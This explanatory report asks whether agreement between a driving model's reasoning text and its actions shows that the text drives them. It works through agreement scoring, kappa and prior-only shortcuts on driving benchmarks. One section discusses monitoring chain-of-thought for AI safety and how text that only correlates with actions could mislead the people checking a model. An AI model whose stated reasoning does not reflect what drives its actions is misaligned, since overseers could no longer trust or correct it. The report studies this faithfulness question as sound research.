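# Whether agreement between a model's reasoning text and its actions shows that the reasoning drives the actions

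## Agreement with an action and influence on an action

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and text as input and outputs movements for a car or robot. Many recent VLAs first generate a short passage of ordinary language, called reasoning text or chain of thought. It usually describes the scene and names a decision, such as slowing down for a stop sign. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 130 driving methods with some form of intermediate reasoning and found that written language was still the dominant form.

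Some benchmarks give these models an agreement score, which is the share of cases in which the action matches the reasoning text. Text and action can match without either affecting the other, so a high score does not prove that the model acts on its reasoning.

### How a driving model writes and then drives

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a driving model that outputs both reasoning text and a trajectory, which is the planned path given as a series of future positions. In one example, the car approaches an all-way stop. In the reasoning text, the car stops because of the sign and the traffic, yields to a black SUV and a white pickup truck, and then continues straight. In the trajectory, the car also yields to the vehicles that entered first. Each trajectory has 64 points, one for every tenth of a second, each with two coordinates and a heading.

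Robots can use the same kind of output. NVIDIA (2026) has extended its Alpamayo models to humanoids, four-legged robots and industrial vehicles. The models output positions and headings, and a separate motion controller follows them.

The usual grade for a trajectory is its displacement error, the distance between it and a reference path, normally the one a human driver took. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over all points, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last point. For predicted points $p_1,\dots,p_T$ and reference points $q_1,\dots,q_T$:

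$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t-q_t\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert p_T-q_T\rVert$$

Two paths that lie 0, 1 and 2 metres apart at three successive points have an average displacement error (ADE) of 1 metre and a final displacement error (FDE) of 2 metres. *Alpamayo-R1* mostly reports a lenient version, in which the model proposes six trajectories and only the closest one is scored. The same formulas can compare two plans from a single model, one made with its original reasoning text and one with altered text. A large value then means that the alteration changed the plan, but it doesn't measure whether the driving improved.

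Displacement error against a recording is an open-loop measure, because the model's plan doesn't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change the situation it faces, either in a simulator or on a road. NVIDIA illustrates the difference with a lane change in its guide to a later model, Alpamayo 2 Super. During an open-loop replay, the car in the next lane keeps to its recorded path, even if a real driver would have braked. A closed-loop simulator can capture that reaction if its traffic responds to the model's car. In the simulator tests of *Alpamayo-R1*, the other vehicles and pedestrians still followed their recordings.

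A driving model usually receives both images and priors, which are non-visual inputs such as the car's current speed, its past positions and a route command. Priors can matter more than the reasoning text. A small version of Alpamayo-R1 that output only trajectories had a best-of-six error of 0.971 metres over six seconds. Adding reasoning text reduced the error to 0.955 metres, while adding a route command instead reduced it to 0.834 metres.

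Research on these models often refers to two training stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate examples, which here are recorded drives paired with written reasoning. In reinforcement learning (RL) post-training, the model generates its own texts and trajectories, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes outputs like the rewarded ones more likely. Developers can choose to reward good driving, good reasoning, or agreement between the reasoning and the driving.

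### Matching the text and depending on it

An agreement score measures whether a model's reasoning text matches its action. Causal reliance is the degree to which the action would change if the meaning of the reasoning text changed and everything else stayed fixed. The direct way to investigate reliance is text replacement, which means swapping the reasoning text for other text, keeping all other inputs the same, and measuring the change in the action. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured agreement and reliance separately in *VLADriveBench* and found driving models for which the two differ sharply.

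The answers can differ because the image, the text and the action can connect in several ways:

- **Causal chain:** image → text → action. The action depends on the image only through the text. If "stop for the red light" becomes "continue through the green light", the plan has to change, because no other information reaches it.
- **Common cause:** image → text, and separately image → action. A red light produces a sentence about stopping and also a plan that stops. The two agree because the same red light lies behind both, and a change to the sentence leaves the plan as it was.
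- **Both routes:** image → text → action, together with image → action. The text has some influence, and so does the image directly. The balance between them may shift from one scene to the next.

A prior, like an image, can be the common cause of the reasoning text and the action. If the car is already braking, its past positions can lead the model to both write about slowing down and plan further slowing.

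Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, used these arrangements to sort language models, with the instruction in place of the image and the answer in place of the action. They corrupted a model's written reasoning and checked whether its answers got worse. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, got 78.2% of long additions right with its own working and 76.4% after the researchers put random digits into it, so the working had little effect on the answers. A false hint about the answer in the instruction cut accuracy to 22.8%. In multiplication, corrupting the working cut accuracy from 45.4% to zero, so a model's answers can depend on its written reasoning in one task and barely depend on it in another.

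The test is only loosely comparable to driving, because the researchers kept each arithmetic question fixed and varied only the instruction around it. Its logic still applies.

In *Correlation or Causation*, a follow-up with newer models, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) found much stronger reliance on the reasoning text in DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with RL to reason at length. Its accuracy in addition fell from 99.6% to 27.8% when they corrupted the reasoning steps. When a common cause produces both the text and the answer, they describe the text as an explanation of an answer the model already holds internally. They expect most language models to mix reasoning with this kind of explanation.

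The design of Alpamayo-type driving models allows the reasoning text to influence the trajectory, but it also allows the images and past motion to influence it directly. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the component that generates the trajectory has access to the model's internal representations of all three at once. The in-car version described in NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) generates reasoning only when needed, so it must be able to plan a path without any reasoning text during routine driving. This is good evidence that a direct route exists, but it doesn't show how much the text contributes when it is present.

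Training data can also make a model's reasoning text agree with its actions even if the text doesn't influence them. For most of the reasoning texts behind Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA had a language model examine a recorded clip and write the reasons for the driver's decision. The language model had to find those reasons in the first two seconds of video, but to identify the decision it also used the next six seconds and the path the car actually took. The texts were therefore written to fit the movements, and a network that learns to imitate both will tend to produce matching pairs, whether or not it uses the text to compute the movement.

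### A toy example

Suppose that two invented models each face 100 moments of driving, and that text and action can only be "slow" or "go".

Model A has two separate parts that both receive the image. One writes the text and the other picks the action. Both react to obstacles in the same way, so text and action agree in all 100 moments. Replacing every text with its opposite while keeping the images the same changes none of the 100 actions, because the part that picks the action never receives the text.

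Model B follows its text as an instruction, but one moment late. In 60 of the 100 moments, the text is the same as it was a moment earlier, so the late action still matches the current text. In the other 40, the text has just changed and the car is still carrying out the old instruction. Replacing each text with its opposite changes the action at the following moment in 90 cases. In the remaining 10, an obstacle fills the image and the car slows down even when "go" replaces "slow".

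| | What determines the action | Agreement score | Action changes after text replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | The image alone | 100% | 0% |
| Model B | Mostly the text, one moment late | 60% | 90% |

Choosing the model with the higher agreement score would mean choosing the one whose text has no effect on its actions. A model that acted on its text immediately would also score 100%, so the score could not distinguish it from Model A. Low agreement doesn't show whether a model relies on its text either. A model that wrote random text and steered by the image would also score badly, and replacing its text would not change its actions.

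Timing can also mislead the replacement test. A tester who swapped Model B's text and looked only at the action in the same moment would wrongly conclude that the text had no effect. Real models have timing problems too, but in one that Nguyen and colleagues observed, the text lagged behind the action. It still called for braking when the car had already slowed to a crawl.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that agreement is necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning. Model B shows that agreement is necessary only if the score compares each text with the action it was supposed to govern.

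A mismatch still deserves attention. In one *Alpamayo-R1* example, from before RL post-training, the text described the car stopping and then accelerating, but the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed. The mismatch alone does not show whether the text had little influence on that part of the plan or the trajectory generator carried it out badly.

### Plausible, useful and faithful reasoning

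The distinction between matching and influence predates driving models that write. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, since people who could recognise the model's true reasoning would not need the explanation.

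To show that an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, they invent a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have no connection to how the system worked. They worry more about a judge who receives a prediction about reoffending with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

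An agreement score is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness, because it checks whether the text would make sense as an account of the action. Generating the text before the action does not show that the text influenced it. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a claim of built-in interpretability needs the same testing as any other explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be measured in degrees and can vary across tasks and inputs. This suits the "both routes" arrangement, in which the text might influence the action strongly beside a construction site and hardly at all on an empty motorway.

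People also easily mistake useful reasoning for faithful reasoning. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves the model's performance and faithful if it reflects how the model chose the action. In their example, a fallen tree blocks the car's lane. The model may write that the next lane is clear and that a dashed line permits a lane change, and the car may then change lanes safely. The reasoning is faithful only if those considerations led to the lane change.

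Alpamayo-R1's results show that its reasoning is useful. On difficult scenes, training with reasoning text reduced the best-of-six error from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, compared with training on trajectories alone. In closed-loop simulation, the share of runs in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. But the comparison used two separately trained models, so the benefit may have arisen during training. Learning to write about construction barriers could improve a network's handling of barriers even if the trajectory generator did not use the text. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be most useful as a scaffold during training. Reasoning text could also be faithful but harmful, for example if a model mentioned a pedestrian who was not there and braked because of it.

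### Why readers of the text should care

Developers already use reasoning text to explain models' actions. NVIDIA recommends it for finding whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action generation, and uses it in safety validation. In its announcement of Alpamayo 2 Super for commercial use, NVIDIA also presents these texts as a way to understand, critique and validate the model's decisions. Other systems show such explanations to passengers. If the text and the action are linked only by a common cause, an engineer who traces a crash to a bad sentence and corrects that sentence has not fixed what caused the crash.

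*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, treats reading models' reasoning as an opportunity for AI safety, because a monitor might catch an intention to misbehave before the model acts. A common cause is less damaging for this purpose. Model A's text predicts its action perfectly, so a monitor could use it as long as the two parts keep reacting to the same things. The danger is that in an unfamiliar scene one part might react and the other might not, and nothing in Model A would bring them back into agreement.

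The case for trusting what we learn from monitoring a model's reasoning text is strongest when the model cannot do the task without writing its reasoning down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work showing that models need to do this on difficult enough tasks, and warns that changes in training or model design could remove the benefit. Driving may not meet this condition, since the version of Alpamayo-R1 that writes no reasoning still plans a path, and its error is only a few centimetres larger outside the hardest scenes.

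## How an agreement score is computed and how much of it is chance

A sentence can't be compared directly with a planned path, so every agreement score depends on rules that convert both into a comparable form. Nguyen and colleagues publish the rules for *VLADriveBench* in enough detail to work through them by hand.

The experiment used three models in CARLA, a driving simulator. Before it plans a path, ORION writes down what the scene looks like, which objects matter, and what the car should do. The other two models were Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained on more data and had further RL to make its text and actions agree. Each model drove three times through 18 short scenarios, each with one thing to react to: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign.

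The score covers only speed, so it stays the same if the text announces a left turn and the car turns right. By contrast, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compares the stated left or right with the car's path.

### Labelling the text

Three language models (GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro 2.5) classify each reasoning text as maintaining speed, accelerating, decelerating or keeping distance. Each text gets the majority label, and a fourth language model chooses the label if all three disagree.

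To check the labels, one person independently labelled 200 texts. Nguyen and colleagues compared these labels with the originals using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when the labels are identical. Kappa was 0.949 for the stated action and above 0.96 for the three other labels, which recorded whether the text mentioned the important object, whether it included anything invented, and which colour it gave for a traffic light.

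Labels from language models can be less dependable than this. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) used three automatic classifiers to judge whether the same 10,276 reasoning texts acknowledged a planted hint. The texts came from language models that had changed their answers to match the hint. A list of 38 word patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the texts. Adding a panel of three language models raised the figure to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 alone found 69.7%. The ranking of the twelve models that wrote the texts also depended on the classifier, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by another.

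Young says the two methods disagreed because the word patterns looked for any mention of the hint, while Claude had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer. Judging whether a sentence is an instruction to brake is much easier, so the high kappa in *VLADriveBench* is believable. But the human check covered only the labels, and most of the choices that affect the score are made after labeling.

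### Turning text and action into speed classes

The benchmark has three speed classes: accelerate, maintain and decelerate. A text can map to more than one class because a phrase like "maintain speed" is ambiguous. At cruising speed it means holding steady, but in a car that has barely started moving it probably means speeding up. The mapping therefore depends on the car's speed, with thresholds at 1 metre per second (a crawl) and 5 metres per second (cruising). The top speed in the tests was 8.5 metres per second, or about 31 km/h.

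| Stated intent | Up to 1 m/s | Between 1 and 5 m/s | 5 m/s or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maintain speed" | accelerate | accelerate | maintain or accelerate |
| "Speed up" | accelerate | accelerate | accelerate or maintain |
| "Slow down" | decelerate or maintain | decelerate | decelerate |

"Keep distance" follows the first row if the car is more than two seconds from hitting the vehicle in front, and the last row otherwise.

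For the action, Nguyen and colleagues compare the car's current speed $v$ with the speed $v_{\mathrm{des}}$ that its controller requests in order to follow the planned path. Above a crawl, they use the relative change:

$$\delta=\frac{v_{\mathrm{des}}-v}{v}$$

A rise of more than 10% counts as accelerating and a fall of more than 10% as decelerating. A rise of up to 10%, or no change, counts as "maintain or accelerate", and a fall of up to 10% counts as "maintain or decelerate". At very low speeds, the limit is a change of 0.1 metres per second instead of 10%. A requested speed below 0.05 metres per second always counts as decelerating.

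Text and action agree if they share at least one class. Nguyen and colleagues call this relaxed alignment. They also considered requiring the most natural class on each side to match, but found this stricter version more vulnerable to noise at very low and very high speeds.

Suppose the car is moving at 3 metres per second and the controller requests 3.1. The change is $0.1/3$, or about 3%, so the action counts as "maintain or accelerate". This agrees with the text "maintain speed", which maps to "accelerate" at this speed. If the controller requests 2.9 instead, the action counts as "maintain or decelerate", which agrees with "slow down". The two requests differ by 0.2 metres per second, less than 1 km/h, but they agree with opposite statements. The request for 2.9 also disagrees with "maintain speed", although it changes the speed by only about 3%.

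| Current speed | Requested speed | "Maintain speed" | "Speed up" | "Slow down" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 3.1 m/s | agrees | agrees | disagrees |
| 3 m/s | 2.9 m/s | disagrees | disagrees | agrees |
| 6 m/s | 5.7 m/s | agrees | agrees | agrees |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.55 m/s | agrees | agrees | agrees |

In the last two rows, no text about speed could produce a mismatch. At 6 metres per second, a 5% drop counts as "maintain or decelerate". "Maintain speed" and "speed up" both match the "maintain" class, and "slow down" matches the "decelerate" class. While the car is cruising, "maintain speed" fails to match only if the controller requests a drop of more than 10%.

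The overlap rule deliberately gives models the benefit of the doubt where a human reader would also be unsure. This is a reasonable way to avoid penalizing vague language, but it means that a point of agreement at cruising speed carries little information.

Other researchers define the action categories differently. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving scenes, uses a similar check to find errors in its annotations. The check has a separate class for stopping. It accepts a stop as a match for "decelerate" but rejects "stop" if the car continues at normal speed. It also covers steering and counts only a heading change above 25 degrees as a turn, so an ordinary lane change would count as driving straight.

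### Averaging over road instead of time

A simulated car makes ten decisions per second, even while it waits at a red light, so a simple average over decisions would give long stops a lot of weight. Nguyen and colleagues instead divide the route into 1-metre stretches, calculate the share of decisions in each stretch where the reasoning and the action agree, and average those shares.

This can change the score considerably. Imagine a car that waits for ten seconds at a light and then drives for two seconds at 8.5 metres per second. It makes 100 decisions while stationary, all within one stretch, and 20 while covering the next 17 metres. If text and action agree in every stationary decision and in half of the moving ones, the average over decisions is 110 out of 120, or 92%. The average over stretches of road is

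$$\frac{1+17\times0.5}{18}\approx53\%.$$

Both figures are valid. Averaging over distance keeps a long wait from obscuring what happens while the vehicle is moving, but it also gives a ten-second stop at a red light no more weight than one metre of cruising.

### What the three models scored

Nguyen and colleagues report agreement by the car's distance from the pedestrian, vehicle, light or sign. Each cell in the table below gives the percentages for far (over 20 metres), medium (10 to 20 metres) and near (under 10 metres). A dash means there were too few observations.

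| Scene | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 / 100 | 99 / 82 / 79 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 91 / 59 / 40 | 94 / 56 / 47 | 100 / 94 / 92 |
| Stopped car blocking the lane | 87 / 64 / – | 96 / 13 / – | 100 / 92 / 90 |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 96 / 50 / 74 | 99 / 82 / 52 | 98 / 100 / 98 |
| Red light | 72 / 84 / 87 | 73 / 67 / 96 | 87 / 83 / 77 |
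| Green light | 76 / 86 / 62 | 80 / 55 / 50 | 90 / 84 / 88 |
| Stop sign | 80 / 92 / 59 | 91 / 100 / 95 | 91 / 74 / 76 |

ORION's agreement scores are all between 74% and 100%. The Alpamayo models match or beat it in some scenes, including those with a pedestrian standing or walking in the lane, but fall far behind in others. The lowest score is 13%, for Alpamayo 1.5 at medium distance from a car blocking its lane. With each cell weighted equally, the average is 89% for ORION, 78% for Alpamayo-R1 and 77% for Alpamayo 1.5. This average shows no benefit from the extra RL for agreement, at least in a simulator that was new to both Alpamayo models. ORION had the advantage of training data from CARLA.

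Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low figures at close range to the Alpamayo models' text, which still calls for braking when the car is already crawling well short of the obstacle. Suppose the car has slowed to 1.5 metres per second behind a stationary car and the text is still "stop for the stationary car". If the controller requests 1.55, the action counts as "maintain or accelerate" under the speed rules and the text counts as "decelerate", so the two disagree. A passenger would probably see no contradiction, since the car has already done most of the braking. Below 1 metre per second, the same small increase would not count as a mismatch.

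The explanation is plausible, but the percentages alone can't confirm it.

Other studies of these models report quite different agreement scores. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, examined 300 outputs of Alpamayo-R1 and found an average consistency between reasoning and action of 48.3%. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, compared 100 pairs of texts and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand and judged 74 consistent. They had first removed 50 texts that misdescribed the scene, proposed something unsafe or made no sense. The scenes, rules and excluded cases differ between studies, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

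### Agreement by chance

Most driving consists of continuing as before, so a driving model's text and actions can often agree by chance. Suppose the text means "keep going" 90% of the time and "slow down" 10% of the time, and the actions have the same proportions but are independent of the text. Both will be "keep going" in $0.9\times0.9=81\%$ of moments and "slow down" in $0.1\times0.1=1\%$. The agreement score is then 82%, although the text carries no information about the action.

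Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds the agreement expected by chance $p_e$, as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

In the example, observed and expected agreement are both 0.82, so kappa is 0. If text and action instead agreed in 91% of moments, with the same proportions, kappa would be $(0.91-0.82)/0.18=0.5$.

"Chance" can be defined in more than one way. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, describes one definition in which each observer tosses a fair coin. Expected agreement would then be 50%, and the two unrelated outputs above would get a kappa of 0.64. Cohen's version uses a coin weighted to match how often each observer chooses each category. This version is more useful for driving because it removes the agreement that arises only because both outputs are usually "keep going".

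Correcting for chance agreement often lowers the score by a large amount. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 language models as judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. A judge with 85% raw agreement had a kappa of about 0.48.

Yu and colleagues' data contain a more striking example. Besides judging the 100 pairs themselves, they built a rule-based matcher that looked up 200 phrases in the texts and applied thresholds to speed, acceleration and curvature in the trajectories. The matcher classed 78 pairs as consistent, which looks reassuringly close to the human figure of 74. But the two often picked different pairs:

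| | Matcher: consistent | Matcher: inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: consistent** | 61 | 13 |
| **Human: inconsistent** | 17 | 9 |

They agreed on 70 of the 100 pairs. With these proportions, they would agree by chance on $0.74\times0.78+0.26\times0.22\approx63\%$, so kappa is only 0.18. The best language-model judge, which also received the position of the lanes, reached 0.76. An automatic score can therefore be close to the right overall percentage but unreliable on individual cases. Yu and colleagues' matcher required every stated manoeuvre to appear in the trajectory in the right order, so its errors don't carry over directly to *VLADriveBench*, which has more forgiving rules, but they do show why checking the text labels is not enough.

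*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa's correction for chance is irrelevant when one set of labels is the truth, because what matters then is how well a judge recognises each class. Yu and colleagues' matcher caught 35% of the inconsistent pairs and accepted 82% of the consistent ones, which averages about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The objection to kappa doesn't apply when comparing text with action, since neither is the correct answer for the other.

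Another problem is that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one class dominates. Suppose text and action are compared at 100 moments on a quiet motorway. Both are "keep going" in 95 and "slow down" in 1. Only the text is "slow down" in 2, and only the action is in the other 2. Agreement is 96%, but kappa is 0.31. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls this a paradox. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* explains why critics consider it unfair. Two doctors may give most patients the same diagnosis because most patients really have that condition, but kappa does not take into account that they are right.

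This criticism matters less when comparing text with action, because a long run of identical "keep going" decisions is weak evidence that the two are connected, even if each decision was right. Papers should publish the full table of counts so that readers can see how often each class occurred.

### Kappa for ORION

Nguyen and colleagues do publish such counts for moments when the car was moving at 2 to 4 metres per second. Here are ORION's:

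| | Action: accelerate | Action: maintain | Action: slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text: accelerate** | 1,357 | 41 | 31 | 1,429 |
| **Text: slow** | 20 | 23 | 181 | 224 |
| **Total** | 1,377 | 64 | 212 | 1,653 |

Text and action fall into the same class in 1,357 + 181 = 1,538 cases:

$$p_o=\frac{1538}{1653}\approx0.930$$

For the agreement expected by chance, multiply the share of texts in each class by the share of actions in that class and add the results. No text is in the "maintain" class, so it contributes nothing:

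$$p_e=\frac{1429}{1653}\times\frac{1377}{1653}+\frac{224}{1653}\times\frac{212}{1653}\approx0.738$$

$$\kappa=\frac{0.930-0.738}{1-0.738}\approx0.73$$

Most of the 93% agreement could therefore have occurred without any connection between the text and the action. A text that was always "accelerate" would have matched the action in 83% of cases. But the kappa of 0.73 is well above zero, and the rows of the table show the association more clearly. The action was "slow" in 81% of the cases where the text was "slow", and in only 2% of those where the text was "accelerate".

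The calculation assigns each action to one class. The published agreement uses the overlap rule and is slightly higher, at 96.5% for "accelerate" and 85.7% for "slow". Those percentages imply that about half of the "maintain" actions, 22 in the first row and 11 in the second, also counted as agreement.

The exact value needs some caution for two reasons. Neighbouring moments in a drive resemble each other, so 1,653 cases from repeated runs of a few set-ups provide much less independent evidence than 1,653 separate drives would. The first row also probably includes many texts with the phrase "maintain speed", which the rules count as a call to accelerate when the car is moving at less than 5 metres per second. If the phrase were read literally, much of ORION's agreement in this speed range could disappear.

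Even an exact kappa of 0.73 would not show why the text and action agree. Chance correction removes matches that arise because both outputs favour the same class, but matches produced by a common cause still count fully towards kappa. Looking at a narrow range of speeds helps a little because it holds one possible common cause, the car's current speed, roughly constant. The pedestrian, the red light and the car ahead could still influence both the text and the action.

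### When the action hardly varies

In the same speed range, by contrast, Alpamayo-R1's text was "accelerate" in 1,357 cases and "slow" in 1,060, and the action was "maintain" every time. Alpamayo 1.5's text was "accelerate" in 1,204 cases and "slow" in 921, and the action was "maintain" in all but one. Any agreement in the published score came from the overlap rule, which in this range depends on whether the requested speed was slightly above or slightly below the current one.

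Kappa is 0 for Alpamayo-R1 and almost 0 for Alpamayo 1.5. The lack of variation guaranteed these values, so they don't show that text and action are unrelated. If the action is always in the same class, it can't vary with the text, and no statistic based on these classes could reveal an association. When both sides are constant, the formula becomes 0/0. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), which uses kappa to compare language-model judges with people, records such cases as 0. A zero in a table of results can therefore mean either that two things are unrelated or that there was too little variation to detect a relationship.

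The classes may also be too coarse to show real variation. Starting from 3 metres per second, the requested speed has to change by more than 0.3 metres per second to leave the "maintain" band. Requests of 3.2 after "speed up" and 2.8 after "slow down" would be a clear response to the text, but both would have "maintain" as their main class. If the controller's target is only one step ahead, a tenth of a second, leaving the band would require a change in speed of more than 3 metres per second squared, which is as strong as firm braking. Nguyen and colleagues took the requested speed from different controllers for ORION and the Alpamayo models, so part of the contrast between them could come from the controllers.

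A finer measure can detect what these classes miss. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the reasoning text and measured the change in the planned path in metres. The meaning of the new text affected the path planned by Alpamayo 1.5 but not the one planned by ORION, which had the higher agreement score.

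## Whether the benchmark can be passed without the reasoning

Most driving benchmarks score only the planned trajectory, by its displacement error or by how it performs in a simulator. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model's written reasoning contributed to the plan. Any model that planned the same path would get the same score, including one that didn't use its text and just continued at the car's current speed.

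Nguyen and colleagues point out that ORION and Alpamayo do well on trajectory measures despite obvious faults in their reasoning. The researchers found contradictions in 14.3% of the 126 ORION texts they read. Alpamayo's text sometimes switched between turning left and turning right from one step to the next.

Researchers can find out which inputs a score depends on by removing the reasoning, the images and the priors in turn, either when training a new model or when testing a finished one. For example, training a new model without images shows whether the benchmark can be passed without them. Blanking the images given to a finished model shows only whether that model uses them, which it may do even if the benchmark doesn't require them.

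### Driving well without a camera

The first warnings about priors came from research on planners that wrote no reasoning. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a simple network on the car's past path, speed and similar readings, without data from cameras or laser scanners. On nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, its average error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used those sensors.

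A human drove that past path, so it could reveal part of the answer. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested a version without it, Ego-MLP, which received only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and route command. The paper compared Ego-MLP with UniAD and VAD, two planners that use cameras, and with a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed. The errors below are averages over one, two and three seconds, and the last column is the share of planned paths that hit the edge of the road.

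| Planner | Images | Car's own motion | Average error | Hits road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 m | 1.93% |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 m | 3.82% |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| Straight on | no | yes | 0.83 m | 8.62% |

Ego-MLP had the lowest error in this comparison without a view of the road. Even the rule that never turns beat both camera planners when those planners lacked information about the car's own motion. Li and colleagues attribute these results to the data, because the car drives straight in 73.9% of nuScenes. In those scenes, a planner can usually do well by continuing as before.

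They also tested VAD, a finished model. With blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the images and halved the speed it received, the error rose to 3.19 metres. A planner should respond to a lower speed reading, but it is worrying that blanking the images had so little effect by comparison.

The last column of the table gives a different ranking. Ego-MLP hits the road edge more often than UniAD or VAD with motion data, as one would expect from a planner that can't see the road. Li and colleagues introduced this measure because measuring distance to the human path had hidden the problem. But a planner can also score well on it without driving well. When they set VAD's speed input to zero, the planned car hardly moved, and its rate of hitting the edge fell to 1.23%.

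Averages can also hide the scenes where perception helps. When Li and colleagues trained one of their own planners to recognise the road layout as well, its average error on straight stretches rose from 0.48 to 0.97 metres, but its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. The overall average got worse because turns make up only about 13% of the evaluation scenes.

### What benchmarks have changed

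*NAVSIM* (2024) scores a plan by what would happen if a car followed it. The model plans four seconds of driving, a controller steers a simulated car along the plan, and the other road users repeat their recorded movements. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) gives the score as:

$$\mathrm{PDMS}=NC\cdot DAC\cdot\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, and $DAC$ measures whether it stays on the drivable area. The other terms are progress ($EP$), time to collision ($TTC$) and comfort ($C$). A plan with a progress score of 0.8 and full marks for everything else gets $(4+5+2)/12\approx0.92$. The same plan would score zero if it caused a serious collision.

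This removes the reward for resembling the human path, but the formula still has no term for how the model arrived at its plan. Models in NAVSIM also still receive the car's speed, acceleration and navigation goal. *S2Planner* (2026) notes that the model plans only once per scene, so the score doesn't measure long drives in which other road users react. *BLUE* (2026) points out that small mistakes also have no time to build up. The second version of NAVSIM adds a stage in which models plan from artificial images of situations that could follow.

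Harder scenes and full closed-loop driving expose the shortcut more clearly. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested AD-MLP, the network from Zhai and colleagues, on more varied recorded traffic rebuilt in a simulator. AD-MLP had the highest open-loop error of the five planners and succeeded in only 1% of its closed-loop drives. *DriveE2E* concludes that open-loop scores still have some value if the scenes are complex enough.

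A benchmark that AD-MLP fails cannot be passed using speed and past positions alone. That is progress, but it does not show that a model that passes uses its reasoning text, since the model could plan directly from the images.

### DriveMind

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of test to models that write reasoning. The researchers built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 moments covering 61 types of scene, from nuPlan, a large collection of real drives with detailed annotations. They sampled rare types more often than they naturally occur, so that hard scenes such as turns and crowded crossings make up about a third of the data.

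Each example contains pictures from eight cameras, taken at a single moment. The priors come as text and include the car's current speed, its positions and speeds over the past three seconds, and a target point on the route. The model has to write an analysis of the scene and a driving decision, followed by the car's position and speed every 0.2 seconds for the next three seconds.

Song and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, with different parts of the data removed. They tested each on 14 types of scene, with 200 examples of each type. These are the results at three seconds:

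| Available to the model | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, all priors, reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m | 2.15% |
| Images, all priors | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m | 2.55% |
| All priors only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m | 2.45% |
| Images, reasoning, priors without past motion | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 m | 5.09% |
| Images, reasoning, route target only | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 m | 5.27% |
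| Images, reasoning, no priors | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m | 6.58% |

A model given only priors, without images or reasoning, did as well as the complete model. Its only information about a red light or a pedestrian came from how the human driver had already responded. The result was similar in hard scenes, where the priors-only model had an open-loop average of 91.53 and the complete model had 91.31.

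Two other models gave similar results. A version of LLaVA-1.6 scored 92.22 with all its inputs and 93.03 with priors alone. OmniDrive, whose designers had tried to reduce its dependence on priors, scored 92.96 with priors and 57.32 without them.

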